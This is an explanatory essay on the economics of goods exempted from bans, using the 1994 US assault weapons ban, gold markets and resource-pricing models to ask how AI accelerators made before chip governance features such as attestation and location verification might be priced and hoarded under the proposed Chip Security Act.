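# Prices and hoarding of goods exempted from past bans, and what they suggest for AI chips made before governance features

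## Exemptions for existing goods, and the question they raise for AI chips

A grandfather clause lets some people continue under an old rule after a new one takes effect for everyone else. The name comes from the American South, where from the 1890s several states required voters to pass literacy tests or own property. Those states exempted men who had been entitled to vote in the mid-1860s, before Black men gained the vote, and those men's descendants. The Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's version in 1915. Lawyers now use the phrase for any exemption based on what existed before a rule changed.

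When legislators ban a product, they often forbid people to make or import new items but exempt those already in circulation. A grandfathered good is an item that stays legal because someone made, imported or owned it before a cutoff date. The exempt stock is all the grandfathered items of one kind that still exist. Rifles, ammunition magazines, machine guns, refrigerant, ivory, cars and power plants have all had exempt stocks.

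The usual argument for an exemption is fairness. Someone who bought a rifle legally relied on the law at the time, and a ban that makes the owner an offender punishes a blameless purchase. An exemption also saves money, because a government that takes goods back has to find them, collect them and, in many countries, pay for them. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and gave ordinary owners no exemption. It bought back about 650,000 guns and funded the buyback with a one-off levy on taxpayers.

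Exempting existing goods can also make a ban easier to pass, because owners and dealers with unsold inventory have less reason to fight it. But the ban then works slowly, since the exempt items continue to cause the problem that prompted it until they wear out. Police and customs officers also have to distinguish legal old items from illegal new ones that may look identical.

### The terms of an exemption

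Two exemptions for the same kind of good can produce quite different markets, depending largely on the cutoff date. A legislature can set the cutoff on the day the law passes, or months or years later. Sometimes it chooses an earlier date so that people who rushed to buy don't benefit from the exemption. The notice period is the time between the first credible sign of a ban and the cutoff date. A long notice period tends to enlarge the exempt stock because factories can keep producing and buyers can keep stocking up until it ends.

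Exemptions also differ in which acts they allow. A legislature can separately permit owning, using, selling and importing existing goods, and a lawful resale price can form only if owners may sell. When the United States stopped production of R-12, a refrigerant for car air conditioners, mechanics could still buy and use what was left. California was stricter with assault weapons, where owners who registered them could keep them but could not sell them to other residents of the state.

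An exemption also requires a way to prove an item's age. For American machine guns, a federal registry provides that proof. A block of ivory has no serial number, so its owner may need old receipts, an expert's opinion or a radiocarbon test. Where proof is weak, sellers can pass off new goods as old, and the exempt stock grows when it should only shrink.

Finally, an exemption may end, although some last as long as the object does. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 lapsed after ten years, which ended its distinction between old and new rifles. A state can also withdraw an exemption. In 2016 California's voters approved a measure requiring owners to give up large magazines that the state had let them keep since 2000, though litigation then delayed it for years. Anyone who pays extra for a grandfathered good risks losing that premium if the ban lapses or the exemption is withdrawn.

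### Accelerators and governance features

An accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models. That work consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally designed for drawing images. The American company Nvidia sells most of them. Operators mount them in servers and wire thousands together in data centres.

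A governance feature is a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) that lets someone verify or limit where or how the chip is used. Four kinds come up most often.

Attestation lets a checker verify a chip's identity and the firmware it runs. The maker burns a secret key into each chip at the factory. On request, the chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, signs it with the key and sends it to the checker, who compares it with a list of approved fingerprints. If the owner has altered the firmware, the fingerprint will not match any on the list. The other features depend on attestation because a chip's report is of little use if the owner can rewrite the program that produced it.

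Signal delay can be used to check a chip's location. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server times the round trip. If the trip takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than *vt*/2. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply to a server in Singapore can show that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion can cause the same delay as distance.

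Metering means keeping a tamper-resistant count of what a chip has done, such as hours run or calculations performed, so that an inspector could check whether a group of chips had trained a large model. Usage licensing goes furthest, because the chip runs at full speed only while it holds a current digital permit, and the issuer can decline to renew the permit of a chip that has gone missing. Intel has used a similar mechanism commercially, shipping some server processors with functions that stayed off until the customer bought a licence.

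An ungoverned chip is an accelerator that lacks the governance features a later rule requires. The same GPU could therefore count as ungoverned under one law and compliant under another. Its status can also change, because software updates can add some features. For example, Nvidia has built support for attestation into its main data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation of 2022, and a location check can build on that. But a permit system that an owner with physical possession of the chip can't defeat probably needs circuits that can't be added after the chip is made.

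### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

No US law yet requires any of these features, though one may soon. The nearest candidate is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025 to combat the smuggling of AI chips to China. Its central requirement concerns only where an exported chip ends up, not metering or usage licences.

The bill also takes a generous view of what counts as security. The original text, released by the Office of Rep. Huizenga as the *Chip Security Act* (2025), defined a "chip security mechanism" as any such mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. A draft of July 2025 on file with the House Rules Committee went on to list examples, among them periodic audits at the buyer's site and periodic certifications by a company headquartered in the United States. Neither of those requires any change to the chip. (Press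 reports call the certifications "attestations", which here means a firm's written word and has nothing to do with cryptographic keys.)

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a vote of 42 to none, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the revised text at length and objects to its pace. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the quoted deadlines are clear. The Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to impose the basic requirement, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it chose to require them, up to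 two more years to do so. The 2025 version gave it no choice. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic rule would be due by December 2027 and any stronger one by about the end of 2030.

Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a cheating owner could move chips about before the inspector arrived.

By July 2026 legislators were working to fold the bill and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this", though he has nothing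 from the company in writing. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports both statements.

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three measures to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and that congressional leaders expected to release its text within days. Passage looks likely because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December the Chip Security Act was still a bill, and its wording could change.

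The latest wording on file, an amendment dated 28 June 2026 at the House Rules Committee (2026), applies the duty when a covered chip is exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. In US export law, such a transfer includes a change of user. The duty does not depend on when the chip was made, so it could apply to chips already sold if they are later exported, re-exported or transferred.

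| What happens to an older chip after the rule takes effect | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|
| It stays in a data centre in the United States | No |
| It leaves the United States for the first time | Yes |
| It is already abroad and stays with the same user for the same purpose | No |
| It is already abroad and passes to a new user in the same country | Yes |
| It is already abroad and moves to another foreign country | Yes |

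This is in effect a narrow grandfather clause. Owners abroad could keep and use an ungoverned chip, but would lose the exemption if they sold it. Foreign buyers could still lawfully rent time on the chip in its current location, so rental rates would reflect part of any extra value. Owners inside the United States could trade old chips freely.

How much an owner would lose on a sale depends on what Commerce accepts as compliance. If an audit or a company's certificate is enough, a five-year-old GPU can comply as easily as a new one, and the exemption has little value. If Commerce requires something only newer chips can do, owners abroad may struggle to sell their older chips at all.

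A chip's age should be fairly easy to prove, because data-centre GPUs carry serial numbers and their makers keep sales records. The March text would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip exported, although Rehman complains that Commerce would not have to keep one.

Nvidia has meanwhile begun to impose tracking by contract. On 30 November 2026 it announced a wider compliance programme. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the main condition is that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, must run Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software. The tool uses server data and signal delay to check whether a chip is where it should be. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud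 Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small share of the millions in service. Still, the programme makes the distinction between old chips without tracking and new chips with it less clear, because a supplier can make software a condition of further sales long before a law requires it.

Other rules apply to a chip's user rather than to the chip itself. Nvidia has also said it will apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills accompanying the Chip Security Act, targets Chinese firms that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. A restriction on who may rent a server can apply regardless of the age of its hardware, which would make chips without governance features less useful to the people who most want them.

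The notice period is already running and, counted from the bill's introduction in May 2025 to a requirement in December 2027, would last about two and a half years. Nvidia and its competitors will go on shipping accelerators during that time, so buyers who don't want a chip that reports its location, or that might one day need a permit, have time to buy exempt ones. Yet accelerators become outdated faster than most goods that legislators have exempted in the past. A rifle made in 1994 shot about as well ten years later as a new one, whereas a GPU is followed every year or two by a successor that does the same work for less money. If a rule of this kind takes effect, will the chips sold before it rise in price, will their owners hoard them, or will they become outdated before the exemption is worth anything?

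## How the price of an exempt stock is set

An exempt item's price has two parts, and they can move in opposite directions. The service value is what the item is worth for the work it does, which is roughly what an equally good item that meets the new rule sells for. The premium is whatever buyers pay on top because the item is exempt:

price = service value + premium

A computer's service value falls quickly, so the total price of an exempt computer can fall even while its premium grows.

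### The marginal buyer

Suppose owners offer 100 exempt items for sale, and 60 buyers would pay extra to avoid the new rule, one of them as much as $5,000 extra. The other 40 items have to go to people who don't mind the rule and will pay only the service value. Every seller would rather sell to one of the 60, so sellers undercut one another until the premium almost disappears, even for the buyer who would have paid $5,000 extra.

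Now suppose only 50 items are for sale. Ten of the 60 buyers must go without, so buyers outbid one another instead. The premium settles at about the most that the buyer willing to pay the fiftieth-highest amount, whom economists call the marginal buyer, will pay to avoid the rule. If that is $300, all 50 buyers pay about $300 extra.

The price premium on exempt items stays near zero as long as there are more of them on sale than buyers who object to the rule, even if a few of those buyers object strongly.

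### Time to scarcity

Let *S* be the exempt stock at the cutoff date, *D* the number of buyers who mind the rule, and *a* the attrition, the yearly share of the stock lost to wear, use, seizure or scrapping. After *t* years, *S*e^(−*at*) items remain. Setting that equal to *D* and solving for the time gives

*T* = ln(*S*/*D*)/*a*

With a stock of 1,000,000 and attrition of 10% a year, exempt items run short after about 30 years if 50,000 buyers object to the rule, and after about 9 years if 400,000 do. The formula treats attrition as continuous; counting the 10% loss once a year gives 28 years and just under 9. Because the time depends on the logarithm of the stock, doubling the stock adds only about seven years in either case, while doubling the attrition rate halves the time.

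The formula's weakest assumption is that owners will sell. Many people keep things they hardly use, and some don't know their items have become valuable. If only 300,000 of the million items ever reach the market, the wait before a shortage with 50,000 buyers falls from 30 years to 18. With 400,000 buyers, there is a shortage from the first day.

The number of buyers may also change. If *D* grows by a share *g* each year, the formula becomes *T* = ln(*S*/*D*)/(*a* + *g*). Growth of 5% a year shortens the 30-year wait to 20 years, and a decline of 5% a year lengthens it to 60. If the number of buyers falls faster than items wear out, the shortage never comes. This can easily happen when newer products do the same work much better.

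The formula also leaves out new supply and assumes that each buyer gets one item and that all exempt items are equally good. Attrition probably isn't constant either, since owners have more reason to repair an item once it carries a premium.

Once the shortage begins, the premium should climb gradually. The closest published model is for collectibles such as old cars and campaign buttons. *11.6 Collectibles*, a section of an economics textbook by Preston McAfee and colleagues, starts with a fixed stock that decays at a steady rate *a* while the number of potential buyers grows at rate *g*. The item's yearly value to its marginal owner then rises at the rate (*a* + *g*)/*ε*, where *ε* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity people want falls when the price rises by 1%. With attrition of 10%, no growth in buyers and an elasticity of 2, that value rises by 5% a year.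 It rises more slowly if buyers can more easily do without the item, because *ε* is then larger. Storage costs lower the price but have little effect on how fast it grows.

The same model allows for a stock so large that its owners destroy part of it. Many people burned Confederate banknotes for heat at the end of the American Civil War, and a $500 note in good condition later sold for $900. Americans threw away perhaps 100 million rotary telephones of one Western Electric model that collectors now look for. An exempt stock could shrink similarly while its premium is near zero, because owners have little reason to store something that seems worthless. Attrition in those years would be high, so the shortage would come sooner than normal wear alone would cause it.

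### When hoarding pays

People who expect a shortage can buy early and hold the goods until it comes. *Speculation and Economic Stability* (Kaldor 1976, first published in 1939) defines speculative stocks as the difference between what people hold and what they would hold if they expected the price to stay the same. This definition also works well for hoarding. Under it, a garage is hoarding if it buys extra parts because it expects a ban to raise their price, but not if it keeps spare parts for its own repairs.

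To see how much the price has to rise, it helps to start with a mine. In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling asked when the owner of a fixed deposit would sell it. Suppose ore sells for $100 today, costs nothing to extract, and the bank pays 5% interest. An owner who sells now will have $105 in a year. If owners expect ore to sell for $110 next year, they hold it back, and today's price rises. If they expect $102, they sell now, and today's price falls. They are indifferent only when the price is expected to rise by 5%, so in Hotelling's model it rises at the rate of interest *r*:

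*P*(*t*) = *P*(0)(1 + *r*)^*t*

This is Hotelling's rule, which has predicted actual mineral prices poorly. *The Pricing of Durable Exhaustible Resources* (Levhari and Pindyck, 1979) points out that many mineral prices fell for decades before they rose. Extraction costs are one reason for the poor fit. A 2009 review, *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, explains that a constant extraction cost makes the predicted price rise more slowly than the interest rate. But anyone with something to store faces the mine owner's choice between selling now and selling later.

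Most goods cost more to keep than ore in the ground. The textbook's next section, *11.7 Summer Wheat*, follows a merchant who buys grain at harvest and sells it later in the year. Some of the grain spoils or feeds rodents, and the warehouse charges rent. The merchant breaks even if the price rises each year by

(interest rate + rate of physical loss) × price + storage cost

Wheat prices climb in this way until the next harvest and then drop. An exempt stock is not replenished, so its price does not fall each year as wheat's does.

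An item's carrying cost is the interest, storage, insurance and physical loss incurred by holding it. Holding the item is profitable only if its expected price rise exceeds this cost. For a $1,000 item, the carrying cost for a year might be $60 in interest at 6%, $30 for storage and insurance, and $10 for a 1% physical loss. A hoarder must therefore expect to sell it for more than $1,100 a year later.

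Obsolescence makes it much harder for the hoarder to break even. If the item's service value falls by a fifth in that year, to $800, the premium has to rise from zero to $300. After two years, with costs still at a tenth of the price, the premium would have to reach about $570.

An owner who uses the item while waiting has an advantage. *Kaldor and the relationship between 'normal backwardation' and the theory of storage*, by Cristiano and Paesani, sets out Kaldor's version of the condition, which subtracts the benefit of having the goods at hand and adds a risk premium for uncertainty about the future price. A cloud company can rent out its accelerators while it waits to see what happens to their price, but a dealer with the same chips in sealed boxes earns nothing from them and bears the whole fall in service value.

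If people expect the price to rise by less than the carrying cost, nobody hoards, and that can go on indefinitely. An expected rise above the carrying cost can't last, because people buy to profit from it and push up today's price. *Interest Rate Dynamics and Commodity Prices* (Gouel, Ma and Stachurski, 2023) builds this asymmetry into a model in which interest rates vary. In its simulations, a rise in interest rates lowers commodity prices at once and usually shrinks inventories. Hoarding before a ban should likewise be more common when borrowing is cheap.

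A premium can therefore appear well before the shortage. Suppose everyone expects a premium of $1,000 when exempt items run short, interest is 5%, and each item has a 10% yearly chance of breaking or wearing out. Suppose also that owners recover the service value by using their items in the meantime. The premium then has to grow by about 15% a year before the shortage. If the shortage is 30 years away, today's premium is about $11. If it is 9 years away, today's premium is about $250. "Near zero" therefore describes the first premium well but not the second, unless few people look nine years ahead.

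Hoarders can also keep a price up by themselves. *Bubbles in Prices of Exhaustible Resources* (Jovanovic 2007) shows that a good in fixed supply can support a bubble in which part of the stock is traded forever and never used. Its example is top-vintage Bordeaux. So a rising price doesn't prove that anyone objects to the rule. Such a bubble seems much less likely in a good that everyone expects to be useless in ten years, since the last buyer would have nobody to sell to.

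### What gold prices show about expected policy

Traders change their prices in anticipation of government action. *Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold* (Salant and Henderson, 1978) studies the years after March 1968, when central banks stopped holding the market price of gold at a fixed level. Governments then owned about 25 times as much gold as the world's mines had produced in their best year. They sold little or none of it until the United States announced an auction in December 1974. Yet throughout this period, the price would rise much faster than the rate of interest for up to eight months at a time and then drop sharply.

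Salant and Henderson explained both movements by the risk that governments would sell. Let *α* be the chance of an auction in the next period, *f* the price if it happens and *P* the price if it doesn't. Investors who care only about average returns will hold gold if today's price equals next period's expected price, discounted for interest:

*P*(*t*) = [*αf*(*t*+1) + (1 − *α*)*P*(*t*+1)]/(1 + *r*)

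Say gold costs $100, interest is 5%, and there is a 10% chance of an auction that would cut the price to $60. For the average to be $105, the price without an auction has to reach $110. Holders need that faster rise to make up for the risk of a collapse. The price also starts lower than it would without the risk. If an auction becomes more likely, the price drops at once and then climbs more steeply.

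In August 1972 newspapers reported that the US Treasury might consider selling gold to domestic users and that the International Monetary Fund would recommend official sales. In July 1973 they reported that a committee working on monetary reform favoured such sales. The gold price fell both times, although no sales followed, and later rose above its previous high.

Salant and Henderson report that gold prices fell sharply whenever an auction was announced, which suggests investors had not been sure the gold would reach the market soon enough. If they had been, they would already have allowed for the sale, and the announcement would have changed nothing. The evidence is a price chart and a handful of dated news reports rather than a statistical test, and other news could have moved gold in the same weeks. Levhari and Pindyck found that the explanation works well for short swings but less well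 for the price over decades. Short swings matter most for a ban, because credible news can move the price of an exempt good long before the cutoff date.

### Forces that change the path

Extra output during the notice period lowers the price after the cutoff and postpones the shortage. Adding 250,000 items to a stock of a million would delay the shortage by about two years in either example above. The price may still rise before the cutoff if buyers rush in faster than factories can produce. It then falls once the rush ends and the size of the stock becomes clear, as happened with several American assault rifles around the 1994 ban.

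Levhari and Pindyck's model of durable resources predicts a similar long-run price path. People want a durable good for the services it provides each year, so its price depends on how much is already in circulation. The price falls while producers add to the stock faster than it wears out, then rises as the stock wears away after production ends. Their 1979 working paper concluded that Hotelling's rule fails for such goods. The abstract of the published article, *Pricing of durable exhaustible resources*, states that the rule holds under competition, but it describes the same fall and later rise.

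Legal substitutes also push the price down. Buyers who mind the rule may switch to a different product that the ban doesn't cover, or to a service that meets the same need. If a lawful alternative costs $200 more than a compliant item and is just as good as an exempt one, nobody will pay a premium of more than $200 for the exempt item. Some buyers will still choose an imperfect alternative, which reduces *D* and delays the shortage.

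Illegal supply has a similar effect, and it can prevent a shortage. Suppose smugglers and forgers pass off 50,000 new items a year as old ones. If 10% of the stock is lost each year, a stock of one million would shrink towards 500,000, where losses equal additions. If 400,000 buyers care about the rule, exempt items never run short. How far the price falls depends on what it costs to make and disguise an illegal item, including the risk of punishment, so better enforcement pushes the price back up. Items with good proof of age may keep some of their premium, because careful buyers will pay to avoid a fake.

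The chance that the law will change can raise or lower the price. A possible repeal lowers it, much as a possible auction lowered the price of gold, and an actual repeal can remove the premium. In the nine-year example, a 10% chance of repeal each year cuts today's premium from about $250 to just under $100. The chance that a legislature will withdraw the exemption also lowers the price. If owners would have to hand over their items without payment, they could lose the service value as well as the premium.

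If buyers expect a stricter rule to make compliant goods less useful, more buyers will instead want exempt ones, and the price of those will rise. Salant and Henderson describe a comparable case at the end of their paper. If people think a government may suddenly want far more housing, houses gain value now and builders put up more of them. Talk of a stricter rule can similarly raise the price of exempt goods and encourage factories to make more while they still can.

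### Telling the forces apart

Most of these forces lower the price, so a researcher can learn little about the cause of a low premium from its size alone. The researcher would want monthly prices for exempt items and their closest compliant equivalents, beginning before the first credible sign of a ban. Those prices need to come from completed sales, because an owner can ask any price and never sell. The researcher would also need to know how many items factories and importers supplied, how many survive, how many owners are willing to sell, and what it costs to hold one. Each force should affect these data differently, which would help the researcher distinguish between them.

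| Force | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Extra output before the cutoff | Production jumps during the notice period, and the price falls soon after it ends |
| Legal substitutes | Buyers switch to the substitute, and the premium stays close to its extra cost |
| Illegal supply | The number of items on sale holds up after lawful production ends, and items with papers sell for more than items without |
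| Expected change in the law | The price moves on political news while the number of items stays the same |

The premium on an exempt item is hard to measure when the item also differs from compliant ones in age, speed, build quality or condition. Hedonic regression is a statistical method that estimates how much each characteristic contributes to a price. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses it to adjust its consumer price index when products change. Its model of men's shirts, for example, estimates how much long sleeves add to the price.

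The researcher collects many prices, records each item's characteristics and fits an equation such as

price = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × speed + *b*₂ × memory + *b*₃ × exempt + error

The last characteristic is 1 for an exempt item and 0 for any other. The computer chooses the values of *b* that bring the predicted prices closest to the real ones, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The value of *b*₃ is the average price difference between exempt and compliant items of the same speed and memory. It estimates the premium if the equation includes everything else that affects the price.

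The bureau did this for 685 desktop computers on sale in June 1999. In *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, it estimated that a three-year on-site warranty added about $156 to the price, with a standard error of about $16. The regression accounted for 96% of the variation in prices. But one manufacturer's name added $257, and another's subtracted $122. Buyers may have been paying for the name itself or for qualities the bureau hadn't recorded, such as reliability, and the regression can't show which.

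The same problem affects any attempt to measure a premium. If every exempt item is older than every compliant one, *b*₃ reflects age as well as exemption. Prices from before the ban help separate the two, because older items had no exemption then. The researcher can use those prices to estimate the effect of age, then see how the price gap changes afterwards. The comparison period has to end before the notice period starts, since evidence from the gold market suggests that buyers respond to the first reports.

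Prices in general also change over time. *Scanner Data, Product Churn and Quality Adjustment* (Diewert and Shimizu, 2023) tests ways to handle this with sales data for laptops in Japan, where new models quickly replace old ones. A standard approach adds a term for each period, known as a time dummy, to capture general price changes. In its usual form, this approach keeps the value of each characteristic constant over time, as *Hedonic Imputation versus Time Dummy Hedonic Indexes* explains. That would hide the change a study of exempt goods is meant to measure, so the researcher should estimate a separate *b*₃ for each year.

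## Production and buying before a ban: assault rifles in 1994

The 1994 law that banned assault weapons federally also required a study of the ban's effects. Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper used hedonic regression to track gun prices through the ban, searching old advertisements for prices from well before the cutoff date. They found that dealers, collectors and manufacturers had all prepared for a shortage that didn't come.

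The ban took effect on 13 September 1994, the day it became law. It covered certain semi-automatic guns, which fire one bullet for each pull of the trigger. Congress listed nine groups of guns by name and added others that had two or more military-style features, such as a folding stock or a threaded barrel for a silencer. Owners could keep or sell any gun made before that date. In *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) estimated that more than 1.5 million of these exempt guns were in private hands.

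Five of the nine groups were foreign guns whose import the government had already stopped in 1989, so the new ban mainly affected American makers. Colt and several smaller firms made the AR-15, a civilian version of the army's M-16 rifle. The AR-15 sold for roughly $825 to $1,325 in 1993. SWD and Intratec made cheap, military-looking pistols, and an SWD pistol cost about $215.

### Prices during the debate

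While Congress debated the ban in 1993 and 1994, distributors, dealers and collectors bet that the guns would become expensive collectors' items. Roth and Koper (1999), in *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, found that the price of AR-15 rifles at least doubled in the year before the cutoff date, then returned to near its 1992 level and stayed there until at least mid-1996. The price of SWD pistols rose about 47% and then fell about 20%. Over the same period, prices barely changed for Davis and Lorcin pistols, two cheap brands that criminals often used but that no likely version of the ban would have covered.

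These prices come from advertisements that twelve distributors placed in a trade paper, *Shotgun News*, between April 1992 and June 1996. The researchers removed general inflation, then ran a regression that allowed for differences between models and distributors. Their full 1997 report for the Urban Institute gives results for each quarter. The results for the AR-15 and its close relatives are below, with the price in the quarter of the ban set to 100.

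| Period | Price index | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| April to December 1992 | 54 to 59 | 18 |
| October to December 1993 | 50 | 16 |
| July to September 1994 (ban begins) | 100 | 14 |
| October to December 1994 | 115 | 3 |
| January to March 1995 | 106 | 21 |
| October to December 1995 | 63 | 48 |
| January to June 1996 | 67 to 71 | 39 |

"Near 1992 levels" slightly overstates the fall, since the rifles still cost about a quarter more in early 1996 than in 1992. Prices also took longer to fall than the 1999 summary implies. They stayed high for about six months after the cutoff date, then came down over the rest of 1995. The peak price is based on only three advertisements, so its exact level is unreliable.

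Dealers' profits depended on when they bought and sold. A dealer who bought a rifle for $500 in late 1993 could have advertised it for about $1,000 when the ban began. One who bought at $1,000 and waited for a shortage would have seen similar rifles advertised for about $700 in early 1996, after more than a year of interest and storage costs.

The researchers also tracked two rifles that the ban didn't cover, the American Ruger Mini-14 and the Egyptian Maadi. Their prices still rose by 82% from their low point, then fell by more than half by mid-1996. Congress had argued at length over which rifles to include, and buyers seem to have bought any rifle that might be banned.

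Rifles that needed no exemption also rose in price, so much of the AR-15's increase was not a premium for being exempt. Between the last quarter of 1993 and the quarter of the ban, the AR-15's price rose only about 20% relative to the prices of the two unbanned rifles. Prices of the Davis and Lorcin pistols suggest that the rifles' increase was more than a general rise in gun prices. Buyers appear to have paid more for guns that a ban might cover, whether or not it eventually did.

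### How manufacturers responded

As prices rose, gun makers increased production. The Urban Institute report compares their output in 1994 with their average for the previous five years.

| Maker or type | Yearly average, 1989–93 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-15 type rifles | 38,511 | 66,042 | +71% |
| Intratec pistols | 33,578 | 102,682 | +206% |
| SWD family | 10,508 | 14,380 | +37% |
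| AA Arms pistols | 6,561 | 17,280 | +163% |
| Calico guns | 1,979 | 3,194 | +61% |
| All five | 91,137 | 203,578 | +123% |
| Lorcin and Davis pistols (not banned) | 282,603 | 184,139 | −35% |

The five groups made about 112,000 more guns than usual, which is more than a year's normal output. Intratec made over 60% of the extra guns. The makers of the unbanned pistols cut production in the same year, so a general boom in gun sales can't explain the increase. The 1994 figures include some guns made after 13 September in versions altered to comply with the ban, so they somewhat overstate how many exempt guns were added.

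Guns wear out so slowly that even a small addition to the stock, such as an extra 112,000 guns on top of 1.5 million, can postpone a shortage for years. If 1% of the stock disappears each year and the number of buyers stays the same, then by the formula in the previous section the extra output would delay the shortage by nearly eight years, most of the ban's ten-year duration.

### Why the price guide and the advertisements disagree

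The 2004 study by Koper and colleagues used a different source, the *Blue Book of Gun Values*, an annual guide based on prices at gun shows and reports from dealers and collectors. The guide shows a much smaller increase. Assault rifle prices rose 16% in 1994 and another 13% in 1995, then fell back to their earlier level in 1996 and stayed there through 1999. The average price of assault pistols, adjusted for inflation, stayed within 4% of its 1994 level throughout the 1990s.

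Koper and colleagues attribute the difference for pistols mainly to timing. The first study was designed to detect short swings and measured from the lowest half-year to the highest, while an annual guide averages such swings out. This explains only part of the gap, because averaging the prices in the SWD advertisements over calendar years still leaves a rise of about 26%, down from 47%. The later study also included Intratec and Calico pistols, whose prices may have risen less than SWD's.

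Annual averaging explains very little of the difference between the two sources on rifle prices. In the 1997 report's yearly regression for the original AR-15 model, the 1993 price is 57% below the 1994 price, so the price more than doubled even in annual figures. The two sources also disagree about 1995, when the advertised price of this model fell by 39% and the guide's rifle prices rose by 13%.

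One possible reason is that a guide dated 1995 prints prices that people reported earlier, so its 1995 figures may partly describe the peak of late 1994. The guide also covers a different mix of rifles. Colt's rifles drove the rise in the guide, while most Calico and Feather rifles became cheaper through the decade without any peak around the ban.

The kind of price probably matters too. Distributors can change their advertised prices within weeks when buyers are anxious, whereas the guide gives a national average for owners and dealers who want to know what a gun is usually worth. Neither source records completed sales, and nobody knows how many rifles sold at the advertised peak. The advertisements are better evidence that prices jumped before the ban, while the guide better shows what an ordinary owner could have expected to gain. In both sources, most of the price increase had disappeared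 by 1996.

### Overproduction or legal near-copies?

Roth and Koper attribute the fall in prices to the extra guns made before the ban and to new models that makers had altered just enough to be legal. The changes could be as small as shortening a barrel by a few millimetres or replacing a rifle's pistol grip with a stock that had a thumb hole. Olympic Arms sold its version as the PCR, for "politically correct rifle". The abstract of their later article, *The Impact of the 1994 Federal Assault Weapons Ban on Gun Markets* (Koper and Roth, 2002), mentions only the surge in production as the cause.

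Overproduction explains the fall in rifle prices in 1995 better than a switch to the near-copies does. If buyers had switched at once, the factories making the near-copies would have stayed busy, but output of AR-15 type rifles fell by 51% between 1993–94 and 1996–97, while output of ordinary rifles kept growing. Many people who wanted such a rifle had apparently already bought one, and dealers still had exempt rifles to sell.

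A delay in publishing production figures also helps explain why prices stayed high for six months after the last exempt rifle left the factory. By law, the government waited two years before releasing manufacturers' figures. Dealers could see that exempt rifles were selling for twice the old price but not how many had been made, so they probably learned of the surplus only when their own stock failed to sell.

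Near-copies became more important later. By 1999–2000, output of AR-15 type rifles had risen 156% from its low point, and factories made more of them in 1999 than in 1994. Exempt rifles still didn't become more expensive. A buyer content with a new rifle without a bayonet mount had little reason to pay extra for an old one with one.

Imports had also added to the supply. Some foreign rifles escaped the 1989 import ban because their makers had altered them, but they still took large military magazines. Americans imported about 19,000 of these rifles in 1991 and 191,000 in 1993, before an embargo on Chinese guns cut the figure to 21,000 in 1994. The 1993 imports exceeded the extra output of all five groups of American makers in 1994. Koper and colleagues think these rifles may have held down the price of American ones. They also note that domestic production of near-copies recovered soon after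 President Clinton stopped the imports in 1998.

Buyers showed little interest in the legal versions of assault pistols, whose output fell by 80% between 1993–94 and 1996–97 and by another 35% by the end of the decade. Intratec went out of business after 1999. Between 1994 and 1999, exempt assault pistols held their price while Davis and Lorcin pistols became about 13% cheaper. If assault pistols would otherwise have lost value at the same rate, the exemption was worth roughly 13% of their price by 1999. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of pistol appeal to somewhat different buyers.

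Neither cause directly explains why the price of unbanned rifles such as the Mini-14 fell. A simpler explanation is that the law's passage ended buyers' uncertainty. They now knew which rifles they could still get new, and they no longer had to hurry.

Koper and colleagues expected the exempt guns to become scarce and expensive eventually. The ban lapsed in September 2004 before anyone could find out.

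### Criminal use and thefts

Criminal use of assault weapons appears to have fallen after the ban, even though more of the guns were available at lower prices. The best national evidence comes from traces. When police recover a gun, they can ask the federal firearms bureau to trace it from its maker to its first retail buyer. Police requested 4,077 traces of assault weapons in 1994 and 3,268 in 1995, a drop of 20%. Traces of all guns fell by 11%, partly because crime was falling. Roth and Koper estimated that assault weapon traces had declined by 9% to 10% beyond the general trend.

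Police choose which guns to trace, so a change in their habits could produce a false trend. But assault weapons also fell as a share of all guns police recovered in two cities with complete records, by 29% in St Louis and 24% in Boston, though the numbers in both cities were small. Nationally, the fall was smaller in states that already had their own bans, as one would expect if the federal ban had caused it.

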